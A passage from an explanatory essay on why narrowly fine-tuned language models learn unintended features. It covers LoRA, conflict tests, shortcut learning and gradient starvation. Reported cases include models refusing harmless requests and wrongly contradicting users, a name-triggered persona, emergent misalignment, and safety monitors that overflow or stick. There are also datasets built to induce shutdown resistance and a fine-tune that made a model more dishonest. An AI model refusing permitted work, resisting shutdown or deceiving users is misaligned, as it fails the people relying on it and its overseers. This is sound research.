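# Which feature a narrow fine-tune learns when its data fit several rules

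## Training data that fits more than one rule

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adjust it toward some task, tone or habit. If all the examples come from one small task or topic, the result is a narrow fine-tune. Such examples tend to have more in common than the developer had in mind. They may share a nationality, an era, a profession and a turn of phrase, and nothing in the set indicates which of these the model should learn. Researchers are still studying what determines the model's behaviour in cases the examples never covered, and how far anyone can predict or steer it. The question builds on older ones in machine learning and the philosophy of science.

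Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Hu and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021) and that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. A network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights. Full fine-tuning changes all of these weights, while LoRA keeps each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted matrix is W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines described in *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

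Generalization is how a model behaves on inputs that were not in its training set. In-domain inputs are the kind the model saw in fine-tuning, and out-of-domain inputs are any other kind.

### Four scientists and 256 rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model to name Michael Faraday, Charles Babbage, Charles Darwin and James Clerk Maxwell as its favourite people. All four were British and worked in the nineteenth century, and all were scientists if Babbage, a mathematician who designed computing machines, counts as one. The model could therefore have learned to like British people, people from the nineteenth century, or scientists.

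With three yes/no attributes (British or not, nineteenth-century or not, scientist or not), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of person. A rule gives a yes or a no to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The four names are all nineteenth-century British scientists, so only the answer for that kind is fixed, as a yes. The other seven answers can each be yes or no, so 2⁷ = 128 rules fit the data perfectly. Data of this sort are underdetermined, and the 128 rules that fit are the candidate rules. Adding more nineteenth-century British scientists would not rule out any of them.

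The count is a simplification, because a model that only memorised the four names would fit the training data equally well. But memorising them does not determine what the model will say when users ask about other people.

The number of rules that fit falls when the developer adds a contrast example, a training example that separates features which otherwise always occur together. If the developer adds a conversation in which the model declines to call Stephen Hawking a favourite, the answer for British scientists of another century becomes no, and 64 rules remain. Each further contrast example of a new kind halves the number again, so seven in total leave one rule. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies the idea to whole training corpora, using two equal-sized versions of Wikipedia text in each of four languages. In one version, every sentence fits both a rule based on the linear order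 of words and a rule based on grammatical structure. In the other, sentences that support only the structural rule replace some of the ambiguous ones. Any difference between models trained on the two versions then comes from the added evidence.

Counting the rules that fit the data doesn't show which one a model will learn. Of the 128 candidates, exactly 64 output yes for Hawking and 64 output no, and the same even split holds for every other kind of person missing from the data. Vidal's teaching slide *Unbiased Learner* gives the general result that a learner that treats all possible rules alike cannot generalize beyond the examples it has seen, so it would need to see every case. Trained networks do generalize, so they must favour some rules over others before seeing any data. One such preference, for simpler functions, is called simplicity bias.

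The person counting also chooses how many attributes to include. Two of the four scientists have the first name Charles. Adding that as a fourth attribute gives 16 kinds of person and 65,536 rules. The data now settle two kinds (Babbage and Darwin in one, Faraday and Maxwell in the other), and 16,384 rules remain. These include "is called Charles or is a scientist" but not "is called Charles", which fails for Faraday and Maxwell. Still more attributes could be added, such as being male or being dead, which are true of all four.

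### Finding the rule with a conflict test

A conflict test is a set of inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers, so the model's answers show which rule it follows. For the four scientists, a good test changes one attribute at a time. Hawking was a British scientist of a later era, Louis Pasteur was a nineteenth-century scientist but French, and Charles Dickens was British and nineteenth-century but a novelist. The developer asks the fine-tuned model whether each of them is one of its favourites. The table gives the answers under the eight rules that each require a different combination of the three attributes, including none.

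| The model favours people who are | Hawking | Pasteur | Dickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone at all | yes | yes | yes |
| British | yes | no | yes |
| nineteenth-century | no | yes | yes |
| scientists | yes | yes | no |
| British and nineteenth-century | no | no | yes |
| British and scientists | yes | no | no |
| nineteenth-century and scientists | no | yes | no |
| all three | no | no | no |

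No two rows match, so three questions are enough to tell these eight rules apart. Three answers still leave 16 of the full 128 rules possible. For example, a model that answers yes for Hawking and Dickens but no for Pasteur may favour all British people, or only those who have at least one of the other two attributes. Asking about Virginia Woolf, a twentieth-century British novelist, distinguishes these two rules. Victor Hugo, Albert Einstein and Albert Camus cover the remaining kinds of person, and all seven answers together leave a single rule.

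Dickens is a flawed test item because his first name is also Charles. A "yes" answer for him might be due to his nationality and century or to his first name. William Thackeray, also a Victorian novelist, avoids this problem.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. Every prediction also depends on background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out this argument, which Duhem used against the idea of a "crucial experiment" that decides between two theories. The same problem applies to conflict tests. If the model answers no to Pasteur, this counts against the rule "scientists" only if the model can identify him as a scientist and would not have answered no before fine-tuning. A few factual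 questions can check the first condition, and asking the original model the same test questions can check the second.

Fine-tuning can also produce a mixture of rules. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small arithmetic task called AmbiMath. Each of its 200 examples gives two numbers and an answer that equals both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. The two rules give different answers for other inputs, such as 17 and 5, where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. On tests like this, after ordinary fine-tuning, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer based on the first number 65.3% of the time and the answer based on the second 34.7% of the time, so there is no clean answer to which rule it learned. It would also be sensible to ask the favourite-people model each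 question many times, in several wordings, and report the share of yes answers.

### Why accuracy on held-out data does not help

Developers usually check a model by holding out a random part of the data before training and scoring the model on it afterwards. The held-out names might be James Joule and Thomas Huxley, who were also nineteenth-century British scientists. Both fit all 128 candidate rules, so a model that had learned any of the rules would score 100%. Holding out more names of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not show which rule the model had learned.

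Training can also fail to separate rules that fit the same data. It lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example answers. Gao and colleagues point out that the intended rule and a misleading one can have practically the same loss on the training data. When they do, the examples don't push the model from one rule to the other.

The usual mathematical guarantees don't cover inputs of a different kind from the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state a standard guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, where L is the rule's length in bits. A 20-bit rule that fits 1,000 examples therefore errs on at most about 1.7% of new ones from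 that source, with 95% confidence. Another 20-bit rule that fits the same examples has the same guarantee, even if the two rules disagree on every input of a different kind.

For supervised training, Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by their loss. Equal loss is good evidence that LoRA learns the examples as well as full fine-tuning does, but it does not show whether the two methods learn the same rule when several fit.

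### Older statements of the problem

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is not enough to settle what one should believe. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 did not buy six oranges, but may have bought one or two. In 1955 Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two rules give different predictions for the first emerald examined after t. Many of the 128 candidate rules are like "grue", such as "British scientists of the nineteenth century, and also anyone who is none of the three". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia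 of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in far more past predictions. This describes how people choose but does not prove them right. It also implies that the choice depends on the learner's history rather than on the evidence, and a pretrained model has a long history too.

The current vocabulary for this problem comes from two machine learning papers published in 2020. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together many failures that researchers had treated as separate. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse at new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the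 hospital's pneumonia rate. In each case the model relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not the one the designer meant. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the designer's purpose. In the favourite-people model, "British" is a shortcut if the developer wanted a taste for scientists, but "scientist" is the shortcut if the developer wanted a patriotic model.

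Geirhos and colleagues built a toy case with the same structure as the four scientists example, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. Shape, number of white pixels and location each sorted the training pictures perfectly. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance once location no longer matched the category, so it had learned location. They say a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken that shortcut, so the network's design helped determine which rule it learned. They also describe conflict tests, which they call "cue conflict". In one example, standard image networks label a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant".

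In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguished two ways a model can learn the wrong rule. In the first, the shortcut predicts better in the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, so a classifier that used the marks had information the rest of the image may have lacked. In the second, which they call underspecification, many different models do equally well on held-out data, and the training procedure returns one of them for reasons unrelated to the task. The four scientists are an example of the second kind.

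The simplest demonstration uses a standard epidemic model. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease passes between people and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so different values of β and D can fit them equally well. For example, growth is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 per day and D is ten days, and when β is 0.7 per day and D is two days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, compared with less than 5% with the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends on where its search happens to start.

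A second demonstration, using real genetic data, is closer to the case of features that always occur together. Neighbouring gene variants are often so strongly correlated that a model can use any one in a cluster in place of the others. Researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each cluster. All performed about equally well on British participants like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and a predictor's rank on the British participants correlated only weakly with its rank on the others (0.135).

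D'Amour and colleagues emphasize that the choice among tied models is arbitrary, citing networks that differ only in the random seed used in training. Geirhos and colleagues emphasize that networks tend toward particular kinds of solution. Both can be true of the same model, but a developer could learn to predict the result of a systematic tendency, and could at best estimate the probabilities of different results if the choice is arbitrary.

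### Which feature, how far, and under which prompts

Three questions about a narrow fine-tune are easily confused: which feature the model learned, how far the behaviour spreads, and which prompts produce it. Suppose the conflict test shows that the favourite-people model learned "British". The model might do no more than praise British people when a user asks for favourites. It might also recommend British holidays and take Britain's side in historical disputes, which would be the same feature with a wider spread. Either pattern might appear in every conversation, or only when the user's question closely resembles the ones in training.

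Experiments can change how far a trained behaviour spreads to other domains while keeping it steady in the training domain. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a trait, such as giving unsafe advice, appears in the training domain and in a different one. When training updated all of a model's layers, the relation between the trait's strength in the two domains was roughly the same across model families and sizes. Training only the last three layers could preserve the in-domain behaviour without the unsafe transfer, so in-domain results alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of model.

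Which rule a model learns partly determines how widely its behavior changes, because some candidate rules apply to many topics. "Answer as a Victorian would" also fits the four names, and a model that learned it would change its views on medicine and travel as well as its heroes. Models fine-tuned to give old-fashioned names for birds have done something similar, answering unrelated questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century.

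Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, observe that the curated tasks developers train on inevitably differ from the situations a deployed model meets. A behaviour can depend on a detail of the prompt that was constant in training and that nobody meant to teach. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) builds such a detail into a later version of the bird experiment. Every prompt in the examples meant to instil the unwanted behaviour begins with the name Michael. Clean examples begin similar questions about birds with other names, such as James or Alice, and take their answers from other lists, including one of modern names for the same birds and one of names from the work of the nineteenth-century naturalist John James Audubon that are still in use. The choice of list can affect what the model learns about bird names,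 and the first name in the prompt can affect when it applies the lesson. A tester who only used prompts beginning with "James" could therefore miss the misbehaviour that "Michael" triggers.

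## What narrowly fine-tuned models have been seen to pick up

The outdated bird names come from an earlier experiment, which is still the best-known case of a narrow fine-tune making a model answer as if it were in a different period. Other researchers have used examples that share a region, a turn of phrase or a kind of harm. In one case, the researcher stated a prediction before the experiment and it turned out to be wrong. In others, nobody seems to have planned for the model to learn the feature it did.

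### Era: outdated bird names

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name a bird when asked. The training answers came from 208 American bird names in Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". *Homeopathic Learning* reports that the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona, meaning a consistent pattern of behaviour that one can describe briefly. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

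A test for this persona has to use questions unrelated to birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses prompts such as "what year is it?" A second language model then follows a detailed rubric to judge whether each answer reads as if it came from the nineteenth century. A high score shows that the fine-tuned model learned more than a list of bird names, but it does not fully identify the rule. All 208 names come from one American book, so the examples share a country, an author and a subject as well as a period. A model that imitated Audubon would pass the test, and so would one that imitated any educated person of the time. Questions about the speaker's country and occupation would help distinguish these rules.

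*Homeopathic Learning* also reports results for two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. The researchers trained each on 600 examples with outdated bird names, all beginning with the user name Michael, and then asked ten general questions. At most 10.0% of the answers to prompts containing "Michael" showed the nineteenth-century persona. Training only on 5,000 such examples did not raise the rate, which was at most 4.9%, but the larger set still used only 208 names, each appearing about 24 times with differently worded requests. The 600 examples had a far larger effect when the researchers mixed in contrast examples with bird names still in use.

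The weak results in open models show that the examples alone do not determine which feature a model learns. Someone who had seen only the GPT-4.1 result would have concluded that outdated bird names teach a nineteenth-century persona, while someone who had seen only the Qwen3-8B result would have concluded that they teach bird names. GPT-4.1 differs from the two open models in its pretraining and later training, and probably also in size and fine-tuning method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

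The original work used six datasets, including the bird names. In their list of earlier cases of this kind, Ye and colleagues mention city names as another of the six, and they say the side effects across all six included era personas and a pro-Israel slant. The slant is a different kind of feature from an era, and it raises the possibility that narrow data about a place could change a model's political answers.

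### Region: coastal and Southern sports teams

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, looked for a political shift of this kind within the United States. He fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA, once on 98 teams from coastal states and once on 99 teams from the American South. Every training example asked "What's your favorite sports team?" and gave a team's name as the answer. Both datasets mixed professional teams with well-known college teams, and counted a college's football, basketball and baseball teams as separate examples.

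Americans associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics, so Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal than the original and the Southern model more conservative. He registered nine questions in advance, on subjects such as abortion, immigration, climate change and the two main parties, and asked each model for a rating from 0 to 9. He took the probabilities that the model gave to its five most likely responses and rescaled them to add up to one, rather than sampling many answers.

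The original model put more than 95% of the probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, and more than 99% for five of them. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely, and on some questions the centre of their answers moved by several points. Their answers shifted in much the same way, however. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave 9, and often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original gave 5. Both also gave higher ratings than the original for their support of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one.

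Terry mainly suggests that the models simply learned to express opinions. The original model tends to deny having any, and when he asked it to explain a rating, it typically began by saying that as an AI it had no personal opinions. All 197 training examples pair a question about a preference with an unambiguous answer. The models could therefore have learned the rule "State a preference when asked for one" from either dataset, and that rule applies to politics as much as to sport.

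The design of the experiment gives this suggestion some support. The two datasets share the same question, form of answer and subject, and differ mainly in region. If region had driven the change, the two models should have diverged. A change common to both more likely comes from something the datasets share, or from fine-tuning itself.

But Terry also raises the possibility that training had damaged the models and some of the new answers were noise. He took some of the most unusual ratings, placed each in the conversation as the model's own answer, and collected 50 explanations of it. Some explanations defended the rating, while others contradicted it or made no sense. The coastal model was the less coherent of the two, and its explanations for a 9 on abortion included "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry found similar confusion when he asked about ratings that matched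 the original model's usual answers, so the confusion probably didn't come only from having to defend unusual ratings. The original model nearly always defended its own ratings coherently.

Further training runs could separate these explanations. A model fine-tuned on favourite colours would learn to state preferences without any reference to sport or region. If it drifted in the same direction as Terry's two models, his main suggestion would look much stronger. If its ratings changed whenever someone reworded the question, noise would be the better explanation.

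The models may still have learned something about region. Terry asked only political questions, which would not have revealed whether a model that had come to prefer Southern teams also preferred Southern food and music. The datasets may also have been less distinct than their names suggest, since several Southern states, such as Florida and Georgia, are on the coast, and Terry does not explain how he assigned their teams. He also trained only one model on each dataset. His experiment is good evidence against one specific and quite natural prediction, but weaker evidence about what the models learned instead. Neither this study nor the bird-name work varied profession, the remaining attribute of the four scientists.

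### Wording and format

A model can also pick up features that have little to do with the subject of its examples. Much of the evidence comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant. They typically combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, so training on the mixture resembles doing many narrow fine-tunes at once. Developers keep the data secret for most commercial models. The data for Tülu 3, an assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1, are public, so outside researchers can compare the model's behaviour with its training data.

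Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched 10,000 of these examples for odd correlations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any given piece of text. Many features have a meaning that people can put into words, such as "mentions of dogs". The researchers ran the examples through a large reader model, recorded which features were active, and looked for pairs with unrelated meanings that occurred together much more often than chance would predict. Prompts with features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) tended to have responses with a feature for "hope".

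The cause was the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". Many of the mathematical solutions contained it because the developers had put it in their formatting instructions to the model that wrote the solutions. It is unclear whether the developers wanted Tülu 3 to learn the phrase.

Several rules could explain when the phrase "I hope it is correct" appears in the data. It might go with mathematics, the notation, problems in several parts, or problems that involve a character. Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied these features separately, which amounts to a conflict test. Tülu 3 also used the phrase on some programming questions, mainly those that had several parts and involved a character, and less often on single-part questions without a character. "Mathematics" is therefore too narrow a description of what the model learned, and the format of the problem had its own effect.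 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own assistant built from the same base model, never used the phrase on these prompts, so Tülu 3 very likely learned it from the post-training data.

A stray polite phrase does little harm, but *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the same kind of error matters more. The title refers to the separate chunks of data that developers assemble for post-training. Each chunk demonstrates a behaviour but seldom includes enough examples to show where the behaviour should stop. If a set of programming tasks used unusually formal language, for example, a model could learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

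Leading models of late 2025 have shown behaviour of this sort. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user that this was wrong, then gave 5+8=13 as the right answer. The model could evidently do the sum, so something about the form of the question must have prompted it to contradict the user. Given a list of suggestions for different kinds of weather ("If it's sunny, go for a walk"), GPT-5.1 wrote a computer program with a branch for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that had "voucher" and "invoice" in its function names, and warned of financial fraud.

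Murray and colleagues built an automated search called SURF to find such cases. It starts from short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian", which the researchers extracted from Tülu 3's training data. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five of these descriptions. The model being tested answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure in question. Descriptions that appear in high-scoring prompts become more likely to appear in the next round. The table shows the percentage of the search's 75 final prompts that produced a clear failure.

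| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
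| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These figures don't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use, because the search keeps the prompts that best elicit them. They do show that failures were harder to find for some behaviours than for others. Unneeded mathematics was rare in nearly every model, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never refused a harmless request, even under a search designed to make it do so.

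The failures also mostly persisted when the prompts were reworded, so they did not depend on an exact string of words. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Apart from the searches for unneeded mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

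For the commercial models, the link to training data is still inferred, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the data. For Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues traced many failures to specific patterns in its fine-tuning examples. The causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation or a broad concept represented by only a narrow set of examples.

Surface features can mislead researchers as well as the model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task such as writing insecure code. They took 6,000 personal finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and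 had another model judge the answers. The first phase made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples then reversed most of the change, and the second round of risky training did not bring the misalignment back, so the model seemed to have learned safety quickly and permanently.

The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues rewrote the safe data so that each answer was about as long as its risky counterpart, and repeated the training. The rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky training could now make the model misaligned again. The first result had therefore depended heavily on the difference in length between the two datasets, which the researchers had labelled "good" and "bad". The experiment does not explain what the model learned from the longer answers, and the main results come from a single model, but it is a reason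 to check length, format and vocabulary before deciding that a model has responded to the content of its examples.

### Breadth: from cyber harm to harm in general

Candidate rules can also differ only in how wide a category they cover. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open Qwen3 language models as classifiers, which companies use to flag conversations where a user seeks help with something dangerous. The models read a conversation and a question such as "Is this a cyber attack?", then answered with a single token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The data on cyber harm were 50,000 synthetic conversations, each labeled by whether the user wanted help with a harmful use of computers.

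After this training, the classifier also began to flag conversations about chemical harm and misinformation, although the question was still only about cyber attacks. Martin and Roger call this overflowing. The rules "harmful" and "harmful through computers" would sort a set of purely cyber-related conversations the same way, so the labels fit both rules equally well.

Surprisingly, the prompt did favour the intended rule. Unlike the bird-name examples, these stated it explicitly in plain English. But the question was the same in every example, so the model could reach the right answer without using the stated rule. A second failure, which Martin and Roger call sticking, shows this more clearly. They gave the trained classifier conversations like those in training but changed the question to "Is the user French?" The model kept answering yes to the harmful ones, although it would have answered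 the new question correctly before fine-tuning.

Overflowing would suit a company that wanted a general safety monitor, but a company that had to send each kind of harm to a different team would have to correct it. The same training also helped with a related task, spotting dangerous actions that an AI agent takes without being asked. A model trained only on cyber harm gained 75% of the improvement that direct training on that task produced. Training on film reviews, an unrelated comparison, transferred less. Martin and Roger largely removed both failures by training the classifier afterwards on ordinary instruction-following examples.

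### Guessing the feature by reading the examples

People reading a dataset tend to notice its subject, but in these cases the subject was often a poor guide to what the model learned. Terry based his prediction on region, the most obvious difference between his two datasets, but the feature that best explains his results may be one that every example shared and that hardly seems like a feature. In the Tülu 3 data, the important detail was a closing phrase that most readers would skip. Jiang and colleagues gave the examples to a language model in batches and asked for unexpected correlations, but it did not report the one involving this phrase.

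Results are easier to explain once they are known. A nineteenth-century persona seems a natural result of training on nineteenth-century bird names, but by the same reasoning we would have expected a strong effect in Qwen3-8B, where it was weak. The published cases are also a skewed sample, since researchers are more likely to report a surprising side effect than its absence. Ye and colleagues note that only dozens of examples are known, and that researchers either built them by hand or found them by accident. In one accidental case, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that made the model more dishonest, and discovered this only after release.

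Ye and colleagues tested how well people can predict what a dataset will teach a model. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They then showed machine learning researchers 64 datasets, some with more surprising effects than others, and asked them to predict a behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing.

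That figure may be too pessimistic for everyday fine-tuning, because the search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to foresee. But a frontier language model scored 86% on the same 64 datasets, so the examples did contain useful evidence about what a model would learn from them, and the human experts mostly failed to use it.

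## How features that always occur together share the credit

When two features appear together in every training example, each still gains some influence over the output. A conflict test, which uses inputs that contain only one of the two, can measure this influence, or credit. Usually one feature gets nearly all the credit, and it tends to be the one the network can use more easily. Contrast examples can reverse this result, which is the most likely reason 600 outdated bird names had little effect on Qwen3-8B until researchers mixed in names still in use.

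### Availability and predictivity

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures of shapes that each had a colour and a texture. They first checked how well a simple linear classifier could recover each feature from the internal activity of untrained networks, whose weights are random. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. Next, they trained networks on data in which two of the features always occurred together and both predicted the label perfectly. These networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, matching the order before training. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label.

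Another of their experiments tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a harder but more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. One half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds and which a linear layer cannot compute. A small network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

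In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it gives the right label by itself, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. They varied the two separately in synthetic data, for example by multiplying one feature's signal by a constant to change its availability. They then compared each trained network's reliance on the more available feature with that of the statistically best classifier. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks preferred the more available one. When the more available feature's signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than that classifier did, even though its predictivity was only 85%.

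The same thing happened with photographs of birds, where the background often matched the type of bird. Enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background or removing the background's colour all made networks rely more on the bird, even though the background still predicted the label as well as before.

In the example of the four scientists, "British", "nineteenth-century" and "scientist" all have a predictivity of 100%, so any preference among them must come from availability or chance. The networks in these experiments mostly started from random weights, but in a language model, pretraining has already made some features much more available than others.

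### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one mechanism that favours the stronger feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and showed that frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed features that differ in strength.

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, the gradient is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose every example contains a strong feature of size 3 and a weak feature of size 1, and the right answer is always the same. The model's score is 3w₁ + w₂, and a higher score means a higher p.

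Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. The gradient for w₁ is three times the gradient for w₂, so w₁ grows three times as fast. Each unit of w₁ also adds three times as much to the score, so the strong feature contributes nine times as much as the weak one. By the time the score reaches 5, p is above 0.99, and both gradients have shrunk to about one seventy-fifth of their starting size. Learning has nearly stopped, with 4.5 points of the score coming from the strong feature and 0.5 from the weak one. The model now gives the right answer a probability of 99% on an input with only the strong feature and 62% on an input with only the weak one.

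The weak feature ended up with less weight because the strong feature removed the error that would have kept increasing it. If the weak feature had been the only one in the data, its weight would have kept growing until the score reached 5, though more slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Using an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its weights, they proved that this happens between two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples. They also showed it in a network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. After they shifted the points slightly, the horizontal coordinate was enough to separate the groups, and the network stopped using the vertical one. Neither training for longer nor switching to Adam, a widely used method for turning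 gradients into weight changes, restored its use of the vertical coordinate.

If the vanishing error is the cause, preventing the model from becoming very confident should help it learn the weaker feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalising large output scores. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images, where colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still learned colour, but it also learned shape.

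This supports the mechanism, with two reservations. The researchers chose the penalty's settings using the test data. Also, a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was therefore more predictive than shape in training, as well as more available.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies a similar argument to transformers. If the loss curves much more steeply along directions tied to syntax than along those tied to meaning, syntax dominates the gradient and the model learns meaning much more slowly. By this reasoning, a fine-tuned model might learn the form of its examples well before their subject.

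### The same competition in animal learning

Psychologists described this kind of competition long before machine learning researchers did. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that a signal, such as a light or a tone, predicts an outcome such as food. On each trial, the strength V of every signal present changes by

ΔV = s(R − ΣV)

where R is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it does not, ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, and s is larger for more noticeable signals. The bracket is the remaining error, and the signals share it. If a light with s = 0.3 and a tone with s = 0.1 always come together before food, the light ends with a strength of 0.75 and the tone with 0.25. If the animal has already learned that the light predicts food, there is no error left and the tone gains nothing. Psychologists call this blocking.

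If the experimenter then adds trials with the light alone and no food, the light loses strength, so the light and tone together no longer fully predict the food when it does arrive. Both gain strength on those trials, but only the light loses it again on the next trial without food. Over many trials, nearly all the credit moves to the tone. The light-only trials work as contrast examples, and in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues compare their own contrast examples to them.

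Other psychologists argue that animals learn both associations and that the signals compete only when the animal responds. Something similar may be true of networks, because Hermann and Lampinen could often partly recover features that a network was not using.

### A model with two features

In the bird-name experiment where the user is named Michael, the model could learn to associate the nineteenth-century persona with the task (being asked for a bird and replying with a name) or with the user's name. Clarke and colleagues describe this situation with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

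Let t be the part of the trait that the task produces and m the part that the name "Michael" produces, where 1 is the full trait. With n examples that carry the trait and k contrast examples, the fitted values of t and m are those that minimise

n(1 − t − m)² + (a + qk)t² + cm²

The first term is the error on the examples with the trait, which contain both features, so the two features' contributions should add up to 1. The contrast examples contain only the task and should give 0, so their error term is qkt². Here q measures how closely their task resembles the original one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

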